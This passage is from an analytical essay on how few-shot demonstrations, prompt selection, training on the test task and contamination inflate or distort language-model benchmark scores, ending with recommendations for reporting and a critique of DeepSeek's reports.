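Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, measured how much this matters. Their main test was LAMA, which asks for facts such as where Dante was born. For each of 41 types of fact they had up to 16 wordings, and each prompt contained five demonstrations. They tested nine models, from 82 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion, and chose wordings in three ways:

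- **Held-out examples.** Pick the wording with the highest accuracy on many other labelled questions.
- **Cross-validation.** Put four of the five demonstrations in the prompt, measure how much probability the model gives to the right answer for the fifth, and repeat until each has been left out once. Pick the wording with the best average.
- **Minimum description length.** Go through the five demonstrations in order, measuring how well the model predicts each answer from the ones before it. Pick the wording that makes the answers easiest to predict.

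The second and third methods use only the five examples. The wordings they chose scored 5 to 7 points below the best one and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. For most model sizes, cross-validation beat the average wording only about 56% of the time. Using up to 40 examples did not clearly help.

The gap of 5 to 7 points may be somewhat too large. Perez and colleagues scored each wording on about 120 test questions and appear to have picked the best wording using those same questions. With a dozen wordings to choose from, part of the best one's lead will often be due to chance.

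ADAPET, a method that fine-tunes a model on 32 examples, shows a similar effect. It averaged 77.2 on eight language tasks when its settings were chosen with validation data, 73.4 with minimum description length and 73.0 with cross-validation. Settings picked at random averaged 73.9. ADAPET's published score had put it ahead of two earlier methods, which scored 76.8 and 74.1, but without the validation data it fell behind both.

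As with examples from the same database, the higher score is realistic only for users who have the same labelled data.

Under the stricter procedure of Perez and colleagues, the five examples still come from the dataset under test, so a "true few-shot" score includes the gain from matched demonstrations, unlike a "true zero-shot" score on TruthfulQA.

### Do optimised prompts transfer?

Software can now search for prompts by proposing many instructions, scoring each on labelled examples and repeatedly improving the best ones. The resulting prompt can fit one dataset too closely, much as a model can during training. *TextReg* (2026) describes optimised prompts that grow longer and accumulate narrow instructions based on particular examples. Such a prompt may still do well on unseen questions from the original dataset while getting worse on harder or slightly different ones. An ordinary test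 split would not show this problem because it comes from the same distribution as the examples used to optimise the prompt.

The size of the loss is less clear. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) reports that searching for prompts that hold up under the worst likely shift raises accuracy by 25 to 30 points on rewriting text in formal language. But the paper's results for individual tasks show a gain of only 5 points on that task, from 63% to 68%, and its table comparing ordinary with shifted data is mostly blank, so these figures are poor evidence for the concern, though it may be right.

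Prompts also transfer unevenly between models, according to *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026). On 559 chess puzzles, a prompt optimised for a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%, a larger gain than from any prompt optimised for DeepSeek itself. Qwen3.8 27B, Jev 1.13 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also improved significantly with prompts optimised for other models, but the benefit depended on which models were paired. The puzzles stayed the same throughout, so this comparison tests transfer between models but not between datasets.

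### Training on the tested task

Developers can also prepare a model for a benchmark without using any of its questions, for example by adding multiple-choice exercises to the training data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) regard this as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but show that it distorts comparisons between models.

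The researchers tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal training compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the average difference shrank to 0.5 points on both benchmarks.

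A second experiment suggests that memorised test questions were not the main cause. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, evaluators normally compare the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, without listing them in the prompt. Newer models had no significant advantage in that format, but they led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag when the researchers listed the same answers as lettered options. Memorising the answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably better at multiple-choice questions.

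The reverse change, removing the lettered options from MMLU, nearly eliminated the newer models' 7.3-point lead. These models had learned to take multiple-choice tests and did not necessarily know more about law or chemistry.

The 19.1 points on GSM8K are harder to call inflation, because a model that has practised on many maths problems may really be better at maths, and someone who needs such problems solved will benefit. Fine-tuning the older models closes the gap by teaching them too, and leaves the newer models' skill intact. The correction shows that the newer models had no lasting advantage once all the models had the same preparation.

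### The same help for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their correction to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

Giving every model the same matched demonstrations can work in a similar way. Suppose two models have the same knowledge, but only the first was trained on multiple-choice questions. Without demonstrations, the first scores 70 and the second scores 50, because the second often answers in the wrong form. With five solved examples, both score 72. The comparison is now fairer, but both scores are higher, and neither shows how the models would do on questions without lettered options.

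In practice, a few demonstrations may be too little preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model five demonstrations on MMLU and GSM8K, and the differences of 7.3 and 19.1 points remained until they fine-tuned the models. Equal demonstrations can even widen a gap, as ten examples did between Gopher and Chinchilla on TruthfulQA. Chinchilla may have been better at learning from examples, which is a real ability but not one that a tester comparing truthfulness would want to measure.

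### When the routes combine

Matched demonstrations might help a contaminated model recognise a benchmark and recall its answers. The GSM8K results give weak support for this. The average gap between old and new questions was 2.2 points with GSM8K demonstrations and 1.4 points with other demonstrations, as we would expect if the GSM8K demonstrations had prompted some recall. But the gap did not shrink for every model. With the other demonstrations, it fell from 6.2 points to 2.3 for Llama 3 8B Instruct but rose from 1.0 to 5.6 for one version of CodeLlama.

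Zhang and colleagues also put GSM8K problems into the format of the second prompt, to separate the effect of the examples' source from the effect of their layout. The results varied considerably with the problems used, so this test does not settle whether matching helps recall.

Recall also doesn't require matched demonstrations. When ERNIE reproduced text from GSM8K, its prompt included a problem about cars in a parking lot that Zhang and colleagues had used as one of their outside examples. But the prompt also used GSM8K's unusual mark before each answer and ended with a real GSM8K question, and either could have been enough to cue recall. Qin and colleagues did not report a version without demonstrations, so we can't tell how much the examples contributed.

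Contamination can also make the effect of a mismatch look smaller than it is. Suppose that matched demonstrations would add 7 points on a set of tweets, with the same benefit throughout the set, but the model has memorised the answers to half of the tweets and gets those right with any prompt. The measured difference is then only 3.5 points. Yuan and colleagues concede that language models may have trained on the datasets in BOSS, so the tiny average effect of matching measured there could be an underestimate. Choosing a recently published test set reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, as *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) points out.

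Training on the task partly replaces demonstrations. A model that has answered thousands of multiple-choice questions has little to learn about the format from five more. This may be one reason the instruction-tuned models in Dogan and colleagues' image tests gained so little from examples. As developers train more on the kinds of tasks found in benchmarks, matched gains should shrink, and the zero-shot score will already include any advantage from knowing the format.

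### Which effect is larger?

GSM8K allows the closest comparison, because researchers have measured three of the effects on it:

| Effect on GSM8K | Average size in points | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the demonstrations | 0.1 | GSM8K examples against outside examples |
| Memorisation and other close fitting to the benchmark | 2.2 (largest 8.0) | Old questions against new ones |
| Training on the task | 19.1 | Newer models against older ones with equal computing power |

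Training on the task had by far the largest effect on scores, and matching the demonstrations had almost no effect. The first two rows cover the same 62 models and the third covers a different set of 56, all from 2024 or earlier, but the difference in models is unlikely to explain why the third figure is so much larger. The third figure also includes real improvement at maths, so not all of it is inflation.

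The order can change on other tasks. Codex scored 6.0 to 7.7 points higher with sixteen demonstrations from the test database than with sixteen from other databases. That is about as much as Perez and colleagues gained by using held-out examples to choose prompts, and more than Reddy estimates for contamination on MMLU. These figures come from different tasks and models, so they show only that matching can matter as much as the other forms of leakage when the demonstrations contain facts that the model needs.

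On TruthfulQA, the benchmark's own examples raised scores by up to 23 points, but nobody has measured how much of that gain would carry over to other questions, or how much contamination adds to the same scores. The comparison is also impossible for the strongest current models, because their developers don't publish the training data and the studies that varied the source of the demonstrations used older or smaller models. Zhang and colleagues ran old and new questions with demonstrations from two sources. A tester with access to a current model could measure two of the effects at once by repeating their test, but with the same number of examples and the same answer format in every prompt.

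## How evaluators choose demonstrations in practice

Evaluators usually let a program choose the demonstrations. One of the most widely used is lm-evaluation-harness, which is maintained by the non-profit research group EleutherAI and has a settings file for each benchmark. According to its *Task Configuration Reference*, the file can specify which split the demonstrations come from, and the program then draws them at random or takes the first few. The file can also contain a fixed list of demonstrations. By default, the program includes no demonstrations.

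MMLU includes a small development split for few-shot demonstrations, with five questions for each of its 57 subjects. Evaluators who use this split all show their models the same questions. This makes their scores comparable, but they can't tell from those scores how much the results depend on the particular questions shown.

GSM8K has no split reserved for demonstrations. Some evaluators draw them from its training problems, while others use eight worked problems that researchers at Google wrote by hand in 2022 for chain-of-thought prompts. The hand-written problems don't come from GSM8K, so they are mildly mismatched with its test problems. A score labelled "GSM8K, 8-shot" could be based on either kind of demonstration.

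### When the settings name no source

If a tester asks for demonstrations and the settings file doesn't specify a source, lm-evaluation-harness tries the training split, then the validation split, then the test split. The code in its *Task Class* logs a warning that using the test split is "not recommended".

Evaluators can easily draw demonstrations from the test set by accident. The lm-evaluation-harness tutorial *Your First Task* ends with two complete settings files, one for yes/no questions and one for GSM8K, and both specify only a test split. Anyone who copied either file and asked for five demonstrations would get them from the test questions, even though both datasets have training data.

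Drawing examples from the test split does little harm if the program excludes the current question. The harness does this when its settings name the test split as the source of examples. It may not when it uses the test split by default, because the check compares the names of the splits used for examples and questions, and one name is missing. Even then, five random examples from GSM8K's 1,319 test problems would include the current question only about 0.4% of the time, which could add at most 0.4 points to the score. On a 50-question test, they would include it 10% of the time.

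Some evaluation software routinely draws demonstrations from the dataset being tested. MosaicML's *Source code for composer.datasets.in_context_learning_evaluation*, for example, excludes only the current question, so a paraphrase of that question could still appear in the prompt.

According to NVIDIA's *Datasets*, NeMo Evaluator looks for examples in a fixed order. It first tries a dataset that the tester has named for the purpose, then a named split of the tested dataset, and as a last resort the final rows of the tested data. NVIDIA warns that the last option risks "gold-answer leakage into the prompt" (a gold answer is the correct answer). The program also moves down the list when a dataset fails to load, so a broken link could change the source of the examples, and only a log message would show the change.

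The first option accepts any dataset, so a tester could switch to mismatched demonstrations by changing one line. Like the harness, the program adds no demonstrations by default, according to NVIDIA's *Benchmark Decorator*.

If a published result doesn't state the number of demonstrations, that number may not have been zero. lm-evaluation-harness' *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* warns that a benchmark's settings file can set a default number for when the tester doesn't specify one. The surest way to check is to have the harness print the prompts it sends.

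### Which models still get demonstrations

Developers test a model both as a base model and after further training has turned it into a chat or reasoning model. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may follow a bare question with more questions. Examples show it that an answer should come next, and in what form. Chat and reasoning models answer questions without examples.

DeepSeek's recent reports follow this division. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses demonstrations in 20 of its 24 tests of base models, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses them in 17 of 20. The number of demonstrations per test ranges from 1 to 25. The tests with 25 include SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Demonstrations about other facts can't supply the answers, so they presumably show the model how brief to be.

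DeepSeek does not list how many demonstrations, if any, it gave the finished V4.1-Flash model in its tests. The tests consist of hard exam questions and long tasks for AI agents, and the agents start from the benchmark's own task description.

Evaluators still occasionally use few-shot tests on finished models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which introduced a reasoning model, labels its result on the reading test DROP as 3-shot.

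Evaluators vary in how much they disclose about where their demonstrations came from. DeepSeek gives the number of examples for each test of V4.1-Flash but not their source. *ShopX* (2026), a report on a model for online shopping, gives more detail in little space. Its evaluation used five examples from the validation split for MMLU-Pro, the first eight on the list for GSM8K, and three worked examples for each part of a set of reasoning tasks. The report also names the harness, so readers can look up the details.

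Reports rarely give scores both with and without examples. *Think Twice* (2026), the report on the Metis-1.6 models, gives two sets of MMLU scores, one labelled as using five examples and the other unlabelled and presumably zero-shot. At least eight of the models compared gained between 1.3 and 4.0 points with the examples, but another fell from 77.4 to 71.9. That model led one rival by 3.9 points without examples and trailed it by more than 5 with them, a reversal that neither set of scores would show alone.

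### Do examples hurt reasoning models?

DeepSeek wrote of R1 that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance", and advised users to describe the problem and the desired output format instead.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, found the same in five other reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. For each test question, they retrieved similar problems from a separate collection, with full solutions written by R1. One example lowered accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. Three examples lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, by 4 to 8%.

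They attribute this to models copying steps from problems that only looked similar and failing to adapt a useful method to a new question. In one case, the example problem did not allow certain adjacent pairs. The test question did not allow choosing a chair together with both its neighbours, but the model treated this as a ban on choosing any two adjacent chairs.

Their illustration of copying is weaker, because the copied idea is true in this case. The question was about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model copied from the demonstration the idea that two groups of four digits must each sum to 18. The digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions to have equal sums.

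The examples contained useful information. GPT-4.1's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 34.0% to 48.0% when it first compared the example with the question, wrote down what carried over, and then solved the question without seeing the example's solution. Some of the gain may come from the extra steps on each problem.

DeepSeek's "consistently" is too strong even for R1. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, Huang and Wang (2025) asked the model to sort Amazon reviews into five classes, from "strongly negative" to "strongly positive". The demonstrations were matched, since they came from the same dataset as the roughly 550 test reviews.

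| Demonstrations | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 91.3 | 86.6 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 68.8 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 79.5 | 86.6 | 81.7 |

R1 scored higher with examples than without at every number tested. With enough examples, a model can learn where these annotators drew the line between "positive" and "strongly positive", which it can't work out by reasoning alone. The uneven curve suggests that the particular examples mattered as well as their number. Huang and Wang used a single random draw for each column, and the models' answers are also somewhat random.

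*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports that one worked example greatly helped smaller models trained on R1's outputs, even on competition mathematics. The largest improvement was 467%, for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, which implies that the model scored below 18% without an example. The full R1 scored 79.8% on that exam. The prompt without examples probably kept the smaller model from reasoning properly, so the improvement is weak evidence that examples help.

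Newer tests suggest that the effect of examples depends on the kind of task as much as the kind of model. *Absurd World* (2026) tests reasoning under altered versions of real-world rules. Adding examples lowered an updated R1 from a perfect score to between 88% and 98%. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is not a reasoning model, also fell, from 89% to 67% on one set of rules. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, three examples lowered scores on mathematics and science but raised them for most models on question answering and summaries. *DeepSEA* attributes the lower scores to examples that gave only final answers, which led models to copy the format and skip the working.

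*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) used solutions written by stronger models as examples on two sets of maths problems. These examples generally gave higher scores than the standard eight, but rarely higher scores than using no examples.

Current evidence suggests that examples tend to hurt on problems that need many steps and help when the answer depends on a convention. It is unclear how far this applies to the strongest current models, since none of these studies tested them. Even *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) used five models without built-in reasoning and limited each answer to 20 tokens, which leaves no room for intermediate steps.

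### The case for matched demonstrations

Brown and colleagues made the main argument for examples, that without them a model may have to guess what the tester wants. *Multi-Target Few-Shot Prompting with Diffusion Language Models* (Xue, Li and Saha, 2026) recommends examples for tasks whose instructions are hard to write, such as applying one edit in many places.

One test replaced sentiment labels with codes whose meanings could be inferred only from the examples. LLaDA, a model that fills in gaps in a text instead of writing from left to right, scored 14.0% with one example and 76.5% with sixteen. On a task in an artificial language, its score rose from 0% to 98.8%. Accuracy rose in all 16 combinations of model and task. A zero-shot score would be meaningless for tasks like these, because the examples define the task.

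Examples also prevent failures that have little to do with ability. In *Pass or Fail?* (2026), which tests models on Greek exams, five examples raised two small models' scores on closed questions by 8.5 and 6.7 points, apparently by showing them the answer format. The examples made little difference on open-ended questions. They were synthetic rather than taken from the exams, which suggests that testers can fix format errors without drawing examples from the test distribution.

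The argument for matched demonstrations is strongest in tests of dangerous capabilities. A tester who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon worries mainly about a score that is too low. People who intend harm can try many prompts and may have worked examples of their own, so a low score would be falsely reassuring if the model failed only because it misread the format. Any honest method of raising the score is therefore legitimate, including matched demonstrations. Because examples can lower scores on reasoning tasks, the tester should run the test both with and without them and use whichever prompt scores higher on a separate set of questions.

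### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

The same score doesn't predict performance well for people who can't supply such examples. For a company that wants R1 to sort customer emails without examples, R1's zero-shot score of 76.8% on reviews is a better starting estimate than 91.3%.

A reader also cannot correct for this by subtracting a standard amount. In the Metis-1.6 comparison, five examples changed MMLU scores by −5.4 to +4.0 points, depending on the model. How much a mismatch lowered scores also varied widely in the experiments that swapped demonstrations.

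Zero-shot scores can also mislead, for instance when a model was trained on examples in the benchmark's format. This is a reason to publish more than one score. If every test switched to zero-shot, readers would still have only one score and would be just as unsure what it predicts.

### What a report would need

Few researchers have recommended how to report demonstrations, and most of the list below follows only from the evidence.

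| What to report | What a reader could judge | Who recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, matched and mismatched scores on the same items | How much the examples help, and how much of that help depends on matching | Follows from the evidence; de Wynter calls for tests on several distributions |
| The source of the examples and the method of choosing them | Which users could expect the same score | Follows from the evidence; lm-evaluation-harness and NVIDIA warn only against using tested data |
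| A search for near-duplicates between examples and test items | Whether the prompt contained answers | Follows from the evidence |
| Scores for several random draws of examples | Whether a difference could be due to luck | Dubey (2024) |

Dubey ran few-shot and zero-shot experiments on 25 classification tasks with BERT, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, mainly to find out whether training a model on a test's unlabelled text inflates its score. Dubey found no evidence that it does. The experiments also showed that it is important to repeat a few-shot test with new samples, so Dubey recommends that benchmarks supply several training sets instead of one.

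Scores on the same items are worth having because they allow a much more precise comparison. If a share b of the items is right only with matched demonstrations and a share c only with mismatched ones, then over n items:

**difference = b − c, with a standard error of √[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n]**

With 1,000 items, b = 6% and c = 4%, the difference is 2 points and the standard error is 1 point, which is just enough to suggest a real effect for that set of examples. With 100 items, the standard error would be about 3 points, and the test could not detect a difference of this size.

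The choice of examples also adds uncertainty to the score. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across draws of examples, an average over nine draws still has a standard error of 1 point.

Five draws of matched examples, five of mismatched examples and one zero-shot run add up to 11 runs instead of one. A developer who can't do all 11 for every benchmark could do them for the few that support the main claims.

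### The list applied to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* meets part of this standard in its base-model results. It gives the number of examples for every test and uses the same settings for all three of the company's models. It does not report where the examples came from, whether they were checked for duplicates, how the models scored with mismatched examples, or how much scores varied between draws. Outsiders can't inspect the prompts because the tests ran on DeepSeek's internal software.

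One missing zero-shot comparison is available elsewhere. DeepSeek tested two older base models on AGIEval, a collection of questions from human exams, without examples in *DeepSeek-V4* and with three to five examples in the later report:

| Base model | AGIEval, no examples | AGIEval, 3–5 examples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.6 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.1 | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | not given | 83.4 |

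Both older models gained 1.3 points, a small gain but larger than the gaps between the models. Using the older report's scores for them would put V4.1-Flash 0.8 points above V4-Flash and 0.3 above V4-Pro. When all three are tested with the same kind of prompt, V4.1-Flash scores 0.5 points below V4-Flash and 1.0 below V4-Pro. DeepSeek avoided this mistake by retesting the older models, but anyone who compiles scores from several companies' reports could easily make it.

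Some of the other margins are too narrow to trust without repeating the test with different demonstrations. DeepSeek treats gaps of up to 0.3 points as ties, so it counts V4.1-Flash's 93.0 against V4-Pro's 92.6 on GSM8K as a win. The difference is about five problems out of 1,319, and another set of eight examples might reverse it.

DeepSeek also measured how well the base models predict the text of its internal documents and code, a test that needs no demonstrations and uses material unlikely to be in any benchmark. V4.1-Flash did best on all of these collections. This is useful evidence about how the models handle unfamiliar text, though a model that predicts text well may not answer questions about it well. For the question-answering tests, DeepSeek could greatly improve the table by saying where the demonstrations came from and adding a column of zero-shot scores.
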